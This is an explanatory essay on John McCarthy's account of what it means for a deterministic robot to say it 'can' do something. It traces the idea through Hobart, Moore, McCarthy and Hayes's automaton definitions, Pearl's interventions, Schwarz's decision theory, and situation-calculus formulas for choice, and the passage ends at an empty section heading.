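# What a robot can do: ability, future alternatives and the separation from blame

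## The question and where it came from

In April 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, wrote a letter about what it means to say that a robot can do something. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *John McCarthy* (2024), he thought that brains somehow hold knowledge in explicit form and reason about it, and he wanted computers to do the same. Such a machine also needs knowledge about itself, including which results it can bring about from its current situation.

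The letter *Free will and determinism* (1984) survives in a file dated 21 April. McCarthy wrote it to Don Perlis, another AI researcher, who had recommended Bernard Berofsky's 1966 anthology of the same name. The anthology collects twenty pieces by philosophers, from Augustine and John Stuart Mill to Jean-Paul Sartre and Donald Davidson, on whether people can act freely if earlier causes settle everything they do. McCarthy thought the philosophers had missed a good deal. He told Perlis that AI researchers could contribute a lot to the subject of free will, and that they needed to do so for the benefit of AI itself.

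A household robot illustrates the terms of that debate. The robot is vacuuming a hallway, and its battery is nearly flat. It can finish the hallway or go back to its charger. Its program estimates the state of the floor and the battery after each course, scores the two results, and starts on the course with the better score. This time the robot finishes the hallway.

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. Whether it holds for human beings is disputed, but for the robot it can be an engineering fact. McCarthy (2000) counts a machine as deterministic when its specification is complete and contains no random element. Anyone with the robot's code, its map of the house and its battery reading could work out in advance that it would finish the hallway. Yet the program selected that action by comparing it with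 another that it was never going to take.

Compatibilism is the view that free will, or the ability to do otherwise, can exist in a deterministic world. A compatibilist can say both that the robot was able to go back to its charger and that its program determined that it would not. An incompatibilist thinks these statements cannot both be true. McCarthy was a compatibilist and thought that AI depends on compatibilism, though he saw no need to take a position on whether determinism is true. He was concerned with everyday freedom, and pointed out that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices but not of the sort of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

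Suppose a robot's battery dies two metres short of its charger. "If the robot had turned back at the door, it would have got there" is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. "It could have turned back" is a claim about what the robot was able to do at a past moment but did not do. Both sentences are useful to an owner who wants to fix the program and to one who wants somebody to blame.

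### Four claims in the letter

McCarthy starts from what he calls the design stance, a term he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett uses it for a way of explaining things that already exist. For example, a robot heads for its charger because its makers built it to keep its battery charged. McCarthy was asking a slightly different question, what to put into a robot in the first place, and in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006) he called this the "designer stance". In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), he had admitted to mistakenly using "design stance" for another idea, looking at what a thing does without regard to how it works, and thanked the philosopher Aaron Sloman for correcting him. In the letter, the design question is what attitude a robot should have towards its own free will and that of other robots and people.

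McCarthy's first claim is that a robot has to apply the word "can" to itself, because it will not choose satisfactorily among alternatives unless it reasons about what it can and cannot do. An alternative, here, is an action or result that the robot's own model treats as open to it now. The robot must therefore have some representation of the motions available to it and use that representation. McCarthy's standard is a reply his younger daughter gave at quite an early age. When asked whether she could do a certain thing, she said "I can, but I won't". The vacuuming robot is in the same position with its charger. McCarthy thought that AI needed a lot of work before a robot could behave in such a sophisticated way, and that even a useful "but" would not be trivial to achieve.

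The second claim is that reasoning about the future matters much more to a robot than reasoning about the past. McCarthy allows that a robot may sometimes benefit from working out what it could have done, since it may then do better next time. But he considers this less important than listing the objectives that are feasible for it now.

His third claim is that philosophers emphasize "could have" rather than "can" because they want to know whether praise, blame, reward or punishment is appropriate for an action. This is a claim about intellectual history, and readers can check it against what philosophers have written.

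The fourth and boldest claim, though he states it mildly, is that the problem of "can" can be attacked without considering praise, blame, reward or punishment. He does not call those other problems uninteresting, and he separates them from one another, noting in passing that a child may call a robot bad without any view on whether to punish it. He kept to this position for decades. In 2000 he explicitly left credit and blame out of his account of free will, and in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) he treats praising and blaming as an advanced notion that needs more structure than choice does.

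McCarthy's history of the philosophers and his claim that "can" is independent of blame could each be true without the other. Philosophers may well have come to "could have" through an interest in blame, but that would not settle whether blame is part of what "can" means. Similarly, a robot might need "can" in order to choose and still need the past tense nearly as often as the future.

### Why the philosophers looked back

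McCarthy agrees with Perlis that one philosopher in the anthology, R. E. Hobart (a pen name of Dickinson S. Miller), was "more or less on our side". In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934), Hobart argues that people have free will only so far as their characters and wishes determine what they do. This is a stronger claim than that free will and determinism are compatible.

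In his first paragraph, Hobart already looks back at finished acts when he defines free will. He says it implies responsibility, merit, guilt and desert, and also implies, once an act is over, that the person "could have done otherwise". His opponents, the indeterminists, hold that free choices have no determining cause. He says they do so to defend morality, because they think remorse and reproach would make no sense if an act came from a machinery of motives instead of the self. Hobart replies that there would be nobody to blame if the act were undetermined. To blame someone, he argues, is to attribute a bad character to the person who produced the act, and an undetermined act doesn't come from any character. It might as well have been thrown into the person's mind from outside by a "freakish demon".

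Both sides in this dispute consider acts already done, because that is when people assign blame. C. A. Campbell, an indeterminist with two pieces in Berofsky's anthology, also starts there. In *Has the Self “Free Will”?* he observes that we try to praise or blame a man only for what we can regard as wholly his own doing, which is why we make allowances for a bad heredity or a vicious environment. Campbell is concerned here with what the man was able to do because whether we praise or blame him depends on it.

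Hobart's account of "can" begins with the present tense. He says that having the power to produce an event means that a certain law holds, namely that the event follows if the person sets about producing it in the appropriate way. A man who walks away from an electric light will not turn it on, but he still can. Willing works the same way for Hobart. I can will this or that because the act of will follows whichever I come to prefer. In the past tense, the same law becomes "I could have willed otherwise". Someone may object that the person as he was at that moment, with that very wish, could not have willed anything else. Hobart replies that this misuses the word "could", which describes the person, who persists, while the wish is only a passing phase of him.

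Hobart even considers the moment before the decision. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, had weighed all the evidence for determinism against the fact that he could not deliberate without thinking that he could now choose what he judged right. Hobart accepts that this thought is true but denies that it counts against determinism. He says that "can" marks the availability of the alternatives a person sees before he has willed. That is very close to what McCarthy wanted for a robot, and it is probably part of why McCarthy thought of Hobart as an ally. But Sidgwick's alternatives are the right act and the unreasonable one, and Hobart's longest examples are of people struggling with temptation. Neither is much concerned with ordinary choices, such as which of two ways to take home.

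One of those struggles applies directly to machines. The physicist Arthur Eddington had asked what significance his effort to give up smoking could have if physical law already settled that he would have a lit pipe at his lips tomorrow. Hobart answers that Eddington has confused determinism with fatalism. A fatalist thinks tomorrow will be the same however he struggles, while a determinist thinks tomorrow's outcome comes about through the struggle, so a different struggle would have led to a different outcome. The vacuuming robot would make Eddington's mistake if it skipped its comparison because the outcome was settled anyway, since the comparison is one of the things that settle the outcome.

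Hobart adds in a footnote that he was encouraged to find essentially his own remark about "could" in the work of the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore came to the word from moral theory. In *Ethics* (1912), he examines the view that an action is right when its consequences are at least as good as those of anything else the agent could have done instead. This view presupposes that people could sometimes have done something else.

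A familiar argument concludes that nobody could have done otherwise. Everything has a cause, and whatever has a cause was bound to happen, so nothing could have happened except what did. Moore replies that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes this morning but could not have run two miles in five, though he did neither. Similarly, when a cat and a dog both stay on the ground, the cat could have climbed a tree but the dog could not. These are real differences between things that never happened, and "could" is the normal word for them. So the word must have more than one sense, and the argument from causes holds for only one of them.

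Moore suggests that, in the other sense, "he could have" may just be short for "he would have, if he had chosen". Philosophers call this the conditional analysis. It turns a statement about ability into a counterfactual, which can be true even if everything has a cause. It also lets Moore explain why we blame a man for committing a crime but not for catching a disease. The criminal would have avoided the crime if he had chosen to, whereas the sick man may well have caught the disease whatever he chose. Blame and punishment act on the will, so they have some chance of preventing the next crime but none of preventing the next infection.

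Moore was less sure of this analysis than the label "Moore's analysis" suggests. He knew the obvious objection, that it doesn't help to say the man would have acted differently if he had chosen to, unless he could also have *chosen* differently. Moore gave two answers. Perhaps the man would have chosen differently if he had made an effort to. It was also possible that he would choose differently, in the sense that nobody, including him, could know for certain beforehand that he would not. Moore was not convinced that these were enough for free will, but he found no conclusive argument that they were not. Berofsky's anthology omits Moore's text but includes J. L. Austin's "Ifs and Cans", a lecture largely about Moore's proposal, and P. H. Nowell-Smith's reply to it, so McCarthy would have met the conditional analysis when it was already under attack.

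### The puzzle as a programmer meets it

McCarthy had run into the problem fifteen years before he read any of this for Perlis. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) listed what anyone building a generally intelligent program must presuppose. Some items are modest, such as that the physical world exists and that common sense is approximately right about it. The seventh is that the problem of free will takes on "an acute but concrete form". People often decide what to do by evaluating the results of the actions they can do, and an intelligent program must decide in the same way. It also needs an exact sense of "can" that lets it prove that several actions are open to it "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

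A program that reasons about its own choices could easily fail in two ways. It might conclude that, since it is deterministic, only one action was ever possible, leaving it no alternatives to compare. Or its designers might give it the false belief that its choices have no causes. The second failure is serious for the program that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had in mind, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and look for a course of action that it could prove would reach its goal. A false sentence about itself among the premises could make those proofs unreliable. It must therefore be possible for "I can go back to the charger" and "I am a machine whose program determines that I will not" to both be true.

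In a footnote, they concede that their assumption of determinism is hard to reconcile with quantum mechanics, but they set modern physics aside as irrelevant to common sense in deciding what to do, and to the free will problem in particular. Hobart's demon suggests one reason why adding chance would help little here. A robot that sometimes turned back at random would be no better at choosing when to turn back.

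McCarthy and Hayes make the problem concrete by setting a standard for an answer. They remark that philosophers have not really come to an agreement in 2,500 years, which looks bad for anyone hoping to base a program on philosophy. They therefore reject as too vague any theory of knowledge that could not, at least in principle, guide the construction of a program that seeks knowledge. This demand for exactness is in some tension with a remark near the end of the 1984 letter, where McCarthy says that the concepts of common-sense psychology break down when examined too closely, and that one stays out of philosophical trouble by avoiding excessive generality. He still stood by the definition of "can" that he and Hayes had worked out, in which signals from outside replace the robot's own outputs. His only regret was not having made it clearer that the many everyday uses of the word call for many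 different versions of the definition.

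## Defining "can" by cutting the robot's outputs

McCarthy and Hayes begin by treating the world as a set of connected finite automata, which are simple machines with a limited number of possible states. Each automaton changes state at every tick of a clock. Its current state determines the signals it sends out, and its current state and the signals it receives together determine its next state. In the house with the vacuuming robot, the robot would be one automaton, and the charger, the hallway floor and the owner would be others. The starting states and any signals from outside determine the whole future of the system. McCarthy (2000) says he chose automata to illustrate free will because they are "as deterministic as you can get".

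To find out what one automaton can do, McCarthy and Hayes disconnect all its output lines and attach lines from outside the system in their place. Any signal may arrive on the new lines at any tick, and the rest of the system stays the same. Automaton p can bring about condition π in situation s, written can(p, π, s), if some sequence of signals on the new lines would eventually put the system into a state where π holds.

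For the robot in the hallway, the condition might be that it is on its charger. If we disconnected the wires from its computer to its wheels and sent signals along them by hand, some series of signals would take the robot to the charger before the battery dies, so the robot can get there. With the wires connected, its program will never send that series. Both statements are true because the first describes the house with the wires disconnected and the second describes it with them connected.

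Nobody could describe a real house as a system of automata. McCarthy and Hayes estimate that an automaton representing one person's knowledge might need 2^(10^10) states. Shapes are also hard to represent, and since a person may pick up any object in a room, the system would need a line from the person to every object. Worst of all, nobody knows another person's internal states well enough to list them. The automata make the meaning of "can" exact, but a working robot would have to store what it knows in some other form.

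### Three automata and a running total

The worked example has three automata whose states and signals are numbers. The states are a1, a2 and a3. Signal s1 goes from automaton 1 to automaton 2, s3 goes from automaton 3 to automaton 2, and s2 is a constant signal to automaton 1.

```
a1(t+1) = a1(t) + s2(t)
a2(t+1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2·s3(t)
a3(t+1) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise a3(t) + 1

s1(t) = 2 if a1(t) = 0, otherwise 1
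s2(t) = 1
s3(t) = 0 if a3(t) = 0, otherwise 1
```

Automaton 2's state is the running total of what the other two send it. All three start in state 0. Automaton 1 sends a 2 on the first tick and a 1 on every tick after that, while automaton 3 stays in state 0 and sends 0 every time. (A total that grows forever needs infinitely many states, but only the first few ticks matter here.) McCarthy and Hayes ask whether automaton 2 is ever in state 1, and whether either of the others can put it there.

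| State of automaton 2 | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System as built | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automaton 1 sends 1 instead of 2 at time 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Automaton 3 sends 1 instead of 0 at time 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

As built, the total jumps from 0 to 2 and never decreases, so automaton 2 is never in state 1. But automaton 1 can put it in that state by sending a 1 on the first tick. In 2000 McCarthy added "but won't" to this line of the example. With that addition, automaton 1 is about the simplest example that fits his daughter's remark.

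Automaton 3 cannot produce a total of 1 after one tick, because automaton 1 is still connected and sends its 2 whatever automaton 3 sends, so the total is at least 2. In his 2000 explanation of this case, McCarthy mistakenly writes that the output of automaton 1 is enough to put automaton 2 in "state 1" at time 1, where the equations give 2. The argument only works with 2, because automaton 3 is supposed to be unable to produce a total of 1.

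The 2000 version also requires states and signals to be natural numbers, and the answer depends on this restriction. If automaton 3 could send −1, it could wait for the total to reach 2 and then send −1 on the next tick, giving 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. So anyone who cuts a line also has to specify which signals it may carry.

Under this definition, the robot "can" bring about anything that will happen anyway. The vacuuming robot "can" make the sun rise, for example, because some sequence of wheel movements ends with the sun coming up, as they all do. This does little harm when the robot is choosing, because every alternative includes the same sunrise. But the robot shouldn't get credit for the sunrise, and McCarthy and Hayes have a separate definition of causing that rules it out. An automaton causes a condition if changing its output would prevent the condition, and no change in the robot's output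 would prevent the sunrise.

### The same cut in Pearl's theory of causes

In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a general theory of cause and effect on a very similar operation, which he called an intervention. In his models, each variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation, sets the variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Cutting the line from automaton 1 is exactly this kind of intervention on s1.

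Removing the equation changes what can be inferred from the signal. In the three-automaton system, automaton 1 sends a 1 only when it has left state 0, so an observer who sees a 1 on the line can infer that automaton 1 has left state 0. But if the observer put the 1 there by hand, it is no evidence about automaton 1. A robot could easily confuse these two cases when reasoning about itself. Suppose it notices that its trips to the charger nearly always go with a low battery. If it treated a trip as one more observation, it might conclude that it could keep its battery full by never going to the charger. Cutting the line prevents this mistake because the robot then considers only how the choice to go affects what happens later, without treating it as evidence about what happened before.

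Pearl's intervention sets particular values and yields what follows from them, usually as a probability, whereas McCarthy and Hayes's "can" involves a search through all the sequences of interventions the output lines allow and requires only one success. Pearl can also intervene on anything in the model, including the weather, but "can" concerns only one agent's outputs. Pearl's procedure for statements about what would have happened in the past needs a further step to account for what did happen.

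### When the outside world interferes

The three automata form a closed system, but a house does not. Doors open, owners come home, and the power fails. McCarthy and Hayes consider two ways of defining "can" when there are signals from outside, which they call can-a and can-b:

- can-a: there is a sequence of outputs that brings about the condition whatever the outside signals turn out to be.
- can-b: there is some automaton that, put in the agent's place, would bring about the condition whatever the outside signals turn out to be.

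In can-a the outputs are fixed in advance, while in can-b they may depend on what the agent receives along the way. Anything an agent can-a do, it can-b do as well, because the automaton that replaces the agent does not have to use its inputs.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the hallway has a charger at each end, and the owner switches on only one of them each morning. A lamp shows which one is live, and the robot has enough battery for one trip. No fixed series of wheel movements works on both kinds of morning, so the robot cannot recharge in the sense of can-a. But a machine that looked at the lamp and drove to the live charger would always succeed, so the robot can recharge in the sense of can-b. With enough battery for two trips, it could recharge in both senses by trying one end and then the other without looking. If the owner chose the live charger only after the robot had used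 up its battery driving to one of them, the robot couldn't recharge in either sense, even though one of the two directions would always have been right.

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes did not know which definition was better. By 2000 McCarthy thought both were likely to be useful. That seems right, because a robot that must commit to a whole route before setting off needs can-a, while one that can look where it is going needs can-b.

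Both definitions take into account every possible signal from the outside world. If those signals include the owner pushing a sofa across the doorway, the robot cannot reach its charger in either sense. People who say it can are leaving out that possibility, and a formal description would have to do the same to reach their conclusion.

Neither definition requires the agent to know anything. Can-b requires only that *some* automaton in the robot's place would read the lamps correctly, even if this robot's program never looks at them. In both senses, a robot can open a combination safe without knowing the combination, because some series of turns would open it.

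### Where to cut

A person has no obvious output wire, and even a robot has several places where we could cut its outputs. McCarthy and Hayes picture a person as several automata, one inside another, and consider what happens as the cut moves inward.

The outermost cut is at the joints, where the signals are movements of the body. This works well for questions like whether a person can fit through a hole. But it also implies that he can jump over a building or run at top speed for an hour, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. Moving the cut to the nerves that run from the spinal cord to the muscles avoids this. The muscles are then part of the system that stays intact, so the person can no longer jump over the building. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never seen one, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

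The innermost cut they describe is at an "organ of will", which makes decisions and passes them to the main part of the brain. That part contains all the person's knowledge of particular facts and tries to carry out the decisions. With the cut here, someone who doesn't know the President's private telephone number cannot dial it. McCarthy later conceded in a footnote that nobody can define such an organ precisely and that it presumably matches no particular part of the brain, but he thought it might still be a useful approximate concept. This cut can be easier to place in a robot if its engineers have built one program that issues commands like "go to the charger" and another that works out the wheel movements.

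In the telephone case, McCarthy and Hayes add that if someone asked whether the man could dial that particular number, with the digits given, the answer would be yes. But dialling those digits *is* dialling the President. If the organ of will may send the order "dial these digits", then some sequence of orders makes the President's phone ring, so by the original definition the man can do it. To get the answer "cannot", one has to limit the organ to orders such as "ring the President", which the rest of the brain can't carry out because it doesn't have the number. The result therefore depends on how the decisions are described as well as on where the cut is made.

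None of the cuts they tried accounts for one everyday use of "cannot", as in "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". The speaker has the physical ability, skills and knowledge to leave. Over thirty years later, McCarthy suggested that people often begin a decision by ruling out actions with obviously bad consequences, and then say they "can" do only the ones that remain. Asked about one of the others, they may reply, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't". Rewiring the outputs would not produce this "can't", because the person has ruled out an action whose outputs were available all along.

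Ever narrower senses of "can" would end with one in which a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy and Hayes call that sense superfluous and see no point in looking for a single best sense. Ordinary speech sometimes uses two senses at once, as in "she could ring him if she could remember his number". The first "could" covers any movement of her fingers, while the second depends on the actual state of her memory.

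The series also bears on Moore's worry that a man who would have acted differently if he had chosen to may have been unable to choose differently. In these terms, whether he could have chosen differently is a question about a cut further in. That question may have a good answer, but someone can then ask it about the next cut, and so on until nothing remains free. An incompatibilist will say that this last sense of "can" is the one that matters, and the definition does not refute that. But a robot comparing two routes cannot use that sense, because it only ever allows one route.

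### Acts or decisions

Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, faces a difficulty similar to the one about describing decisions. Its standard rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. But Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that nobody can apply this rule to a real agent without first settling what the agent's options are.

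An agent's options should not include every act it can perform, though that is the natural definition, because some descriptions of acts assume success. Suppose the vacuuming robot is at the top of a wet staircase. It gives itself an 80% chance of reaching its charger, worth 10, and a 20% chance of sliding down the stairs, worth −50. Staying put is worth 0. The option "drive towards the charger" scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the robot should stay where it is. But if "reach the charger" is on its list of options, that option scores 10, because a robot that reaches its charger has by definition not fallen down the stairs. The robot may well be able to reach the charger, but it should not choose as though success were certain. Schwarz's own example is a wild berry that is in fact a blueberry but might, for all you know, be poisonous. Treating "eat a blueberry" as an option leaves the risk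 of poison out of the calculation.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has a similar case, which Schwarz quotes on his blog. Jane is out hiking and comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden thinks that she ought not to ford it. *Options and the subjective ought* (Hedden 2012) proposes that an agent's options are the decisions it is able to make. On this view, Jane is uncertain whether deciding to ford the creek would get her across. In the robot's case, this moves the cut from the joints to the organ of will.

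Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but doesn't go far enough. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is an experienced marksman who aims at a distant target, adjusting his stance to the wind and to the quirks of his rifle. He is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. "I'll shoot at the target" describes all of them equally well. A description exact enough to pick out one would have to list torques, which the marksman doesn't know.

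In Schwarz's other problem, someone at a fork in the road is free to turn right, but a demon is watching their brain and will strike as soon as they are about to decide to turn left. They cannot decide to turn left, and they can't discover this by introspection. So an agent can be wrong even about which decisions it is able to make, however far inward the cut goes. Hedden accepts that the agent lacks the ability to decide to turn left. He and Schwarz both set these cases aside as ones that decision theory doesn't cover, which leaves them unresolved.

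Schwarz models his own solution on robots. He gives each motor command a label in the robot's probability calculations that has no built-in meaning, such as "move left". The robot learns from experience that it usually moves left after choosing the label L, but less often when the floor is slippery. If it assigns probability 0.8 to moving left after L and 0.2 to staying in place, then choosing L means taking that gamble, and it revises the probabilities as it learns more. Schwarz thinks all rational choice works like this, with internal control states taking the place of motor commands in people. He notes that AI researchers already commonly represent options in roughly this way.

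His labels stand for the signals on the cut line, and what the robot has learned about them is its imperfect knowledge of the system on the other side. A robot needs this list of signals as well as McCarthy and Hayes's "can". Their definition determines which results the robot can achieve, whether or not it knows how. But to act, the robot has to choose among the signals it can send, and it should take into account the chance that each will fail.

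### Does character not matter?

By both can-a and can-b, what an automaton can do depends only on its place in the system, not on what is inside it. In the example, automaton 3 starts at 0 and its own equations keep it there, so it always sends 0. Yet by the definition it can push the total to 4 on the first tick, because a 1 on its line would do so. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is somewhat counter-intuitive. Most people would say that a trained cyclist can do things a beginner can't, even on the same bicycle.

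They reply by moving the cut inward, behind the muscles and skills, which then count as part of the agent's surroundings. The cyclist and the beginner then differ in what they can do because their wills are in different bodies. In 2000 McCarthy repeated both the admission and the reply, and he concluded, among other things, that an agent's environment, rather than its internal structure, determines what it can do.

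This handles strength and training, but it works less well for fears and habits. Schwarz asks whether someone with severe arachnophobia could have wanted to touch the spider on the wall, and leaves the question open. If the cut is at the nerves, the person can touch it. A cut deep enough to put the fear on the outside might mean that the person can't, but nobody knows where that cut would be.

On Schwarz's own account, what an agent can do depends on what goes on inside it. He compares falling out of a helicopter, where nothing you think will change where you land, with reaching a junction on a hike, where the path you take depends on what you believe and want. On his view, an agent can do something if some decision available to it would bring it about, and a decision is available only if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. A brick wired to the robot's wheels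 can drive to the charger in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, since some sequence of signals on its wires would get it there, but it can't on Schwarz's account, because a brick has no beliefs or desires to vary.

An engineer might still find the result about the brick useful before anyone writes the program. It means that the wheels, the battery and the floor are all good enough, and that a better program in the brick's place would succeed. But the definition is a poor account of what people mean when they say that a brick can't drive, and McCarthy and Hayes claimed only that it matches common sense "in many cases".

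### Who has the outputs?

This definition assumes that the world is already divided into automata. McCarthy and Hayes point out that the same situation can be divided in different ways, which may give different answers about what a given part can do. They imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a number of people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The automaton made of heads can make everybody lift the table at once, which may be more than any one person at the meeting can do.

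The Martian who sees people argues that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads. He is especially convincing when he points out that the heads will stop interacting with each other after the meeting but will keep interacting with their bodies.

McCarthy and Hayes also give a mathematical version of the argument. They take a machine with k states and no inputs, and assign each state its own cell in a grid with m rows, n columns and at least k cells. This describes the machine as two smaller machines, one whose state is the row and one whose state is the column. In general, each must signal its exact state to the other, but sometimes several signals have the same effect on the receiver and can be merged. A division is good if each half needs only a few different signals.

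McCarthy and Hayes say that a count would show good divisions to be rare, and that the result is not worth working out in detail. The count is easy for a small case. A machine with 100 states has 100^100, or 10^200, possible transition rules, since each state can lead to any of the 100. There are 100! ways of arranging the states in a 10-by-10 grid and about 10^46 ways of building two ten-state halves that each send only two different signals. Multiplying these, and dividing by the number of ways of renaming the rows, columns and signals, leaves at most about 2 × 10^190 machines with such a division, which is fewer than one in a billion. They infer that a machine with one good division would be very unlikely to have another that was really different, and conclude that the usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a unique and objective status.

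The count is correct, but it treats the world as if it were drawn at random from all possible machines. Orderly systems can easily have more than one good division. For example, two lamps that each switch between on and off at every tick divide equally well into two lamps that never affect each other, or into one lamp that switches and the unchanging fact of whether they match. McCarthy and Hayes also need more than one division, because they treat a person as a single automaton for some questions and as several for others. McCarthy's 1975 file *Notes on Automata and Artificial Intelligence* seems to allow for this. It proposes to regard the world as a family of automaton systems linked by mappings from one to another.

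We can still use the Martian's test, by which the better division is the one with looser connections between its parts. It favours the ordinary answer for people at a meeting, but not necessarily for robots. Suppose one central computer plans the routes of all forty robots in a warehouse together. The forty sets of plans depend on each other far more closely than any of them depends on a particular pair of wheels. By the test, the Martian who groups the heads together is now right, and the warehouse contains one agent with forty bodies. The central computer can clear an aisle blocked by three robots, even though none of the three can clear it by changing only its own movements.

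## How a deterministic robot chooses among alternatives

Under McCarthy and Hayes's definition, the robot in the hallway can achieve many results, but it still has to pick one. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, which he worked on from 2002 to 2005, McCarthy divides this job between two parts of the robot. One works out which actions are available and what each would lead to. The other finds the outcome the robot prefers and carries out the action that leads to it. Both parts can be fully deterministic.

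McCarthy writes the theory in situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is roughly the state of things at one moment and events lead from one situation to another. Result(e, s) is the situation that would follow if event e happened in situation s. Many different events could happen in s, and Result gives the next situation for each, so the situations form a tree. AI researchers call this branching time. Occurs(e, s) means that e actually happens in s, so the next situation is Result(e, s). If such statements cover every situation, only one path through the tree is taken.

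### Greedy John

Suppose an actor has two actions, a1 and a2. Two formulas settle which one happens:

```
Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    a1 if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)), otherwise a2
```

In words, the actor does whatever Choose picks, and Choose picks a1 if the actor prefers its result to the result of a2. Otherwise it picks a2. (McCarthy varies the number of arguments that Does takes, and this is the simplest consistent version.)

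His example is a man he calls greedy John, who is in situation S0:

```
Result(A1, S0) = S1
Result(A2, S0) = S2
Wealth(John, S1) = $2,000,000
Wealth(John, S2) = $1,000,000
if Wealth(John, s) > Wealth(John, s′) then Prefers(John, s, s′)
```

John is richer in S1 than in S2, so he prefers S1. Since S1 is the result of A1 and S2 is the result of A2, Choose returns A1, and the first formula gives Occurs(Does(John, A1), S0). The next situation is therefore S1. McCarthy concludes only that John does A1, but we can also prove that John does not do A2. If he did, the next situation would be S2, and S1 and S2 cannot be the same situation because John has different amounts of money in them.

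The theory now contains a proof that John will not do A2, and it still contains the statement that A2 would make him a millionaire. These don't conflict, because Result describes what an action would lead to, while Occurs describes what happens. The proof depends on the statement about A2 because John has to compare A1 with an alternative. A program that works this way can represent the fact that it is deterministic without inferring that it has no alternatives.

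For brevity, McCarthy leaves out the step of assuming that A1 and A2 are the only actions available. The conclusion depends on this assumption because the formulas do not rule out a third action worth $3 million. The step requires nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a program may withdraw a conclusion when it learns more.

S1 and S2 are also approximate situations in the actor's own theory, not complete states of the world. The vacuuming robot's version of "the result of going back to the charger" might include its location and battery level but nothing about the cat. McCarthy thinks deciding what such a situation should contain is part of the problem of building human-level AI. Because these situations belong to the robot's theory, there can be a tree of possible futures even in a deterministic world, as something the robot computes with. According to McCarthy, people feel they have free will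 because they compute with the same kind of tree and can introspect on the stage where they have listed their choices.

Very little behaviour meets this standard. An animal that blinks when something flies at its eye reacts without comparing outcomes. If it weighed what lay beyond some bushes against the danger of getting hit in the eye on the way through, it would be exercising free will in McCarthy's sense. He thought that almost no animals do this, and that people often practise a skill so that they no longer have to.

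### When two actions tie

Suppose A1 and A2 would each leave John with $1 million. The formula about wealth gives him a preference only when one amount is greater, so we assume he has none here. The condition in Choose then fails, and John does A2 because it comes second. This is still deterministic, but it depends on the order in which someone wrote the actions, and reversing that order would make him do A1. If the theory allows both orders, it implies that John does both actions, which is a contradiction when they lead to different situations. A programmer therefore has to fix the order or add another rule for ties.

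In *7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks #5 & #6*, a programmer who blogs as gigasquid (2012) added such a rule to a tic-tac-toe program built on McCarthy's scheme. The program looks one move ahead and attaches one of three beliefs to each possible move: that it will win, that its opponent will win, or that no one will. It takes a winning square if there is one, blocks its opponent if it has to, and otherwise picks a square at random. Gigasquid points out that the random choice is arbitrary and that free will in McCarthy's sense does not require it. The program could just as well take the first open square. Randomness matters in games where an opponent can exploit a predictable player, but McCarthy leaves those out of his simple theory.

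### "I can, but I won't"

McCarthy had formalized a similar idea in 2000, taking his daughter's remark as the motto of the paper. A note gives the source as "Sarah McCarthy, at age 4, personal communication". He offered the formulas as a reply to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who thought that complexity was essential to free action. McCarthy disagreed and looked for the smallest example he could find. It has three axioms, where a and a′ are actions and "<good" means "is not as good as":

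```
1.  Possible(a, s) → Can(Result(a, s), s)

2.  Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ (∀s′)(Can(s′, s) → s′ <good Result(a, s))
        → Should(a, s)

3.  Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(a′, s) <good Result(a, s)
        → ¬WillDo(a′, s)
```

The first axiom is that if an action is possible, the robot can achieve the situation it leads to. The second is meant to pick out the action the robot should take. The third is that the robot will not take an action if it could achieve something better.

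The second axiom doesn't work as written. McCarthy explains it in English as covering the case where every *other* achievable situation is less good. In the copy of the paper on the website of the programming language SWI-Prolog, the formula leaves out "other", so the slip may not be McCarthy's own. Suppose finishing the hallway is the best the robot can do. A finished hallway is itself one of the achievable situations, so the axiom requires it to be less good than itself. Nothing is, and the robot never gets a "should". The repair is to put the missing word back:

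```
2′. Can(Result(a, s), s)
    ∧ (∀s′)(Can(s′, s) ∧ s′ ≠ Result(a, s) → s′ <good Result(a, s))
        → Should(a, s)
```

With this version, the robot should finish the hallway. By the first axiom it can also go back to its charger, and by the third it won't. This is the child's remark with "and" in place of "but". McCarthy notes that "p but q" is true in exactly the same cases as "p and q", although people use the two sentences differently.

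The remark needs only the first and third axioms, so the mistake in the second doesn't affect it. But even after the repair, nothing connects what the robot should do with what it does. The axioms rule out the worse actions without implying that the best one happens, and the Occurs formula of the later paper supplies the missing connection. If two different outcomes are equally good and better than all the rest, the repaired axiom doesn't imply that the robot should bring about either, and the third axiom excludes neither. We could change "every other achievable situation is less good" to "no achievable situation is better". Then both actions would count as ones the robot should take, which means that it may take either, and something else has to determine which one it takes.

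### Shorter lists and longer ones

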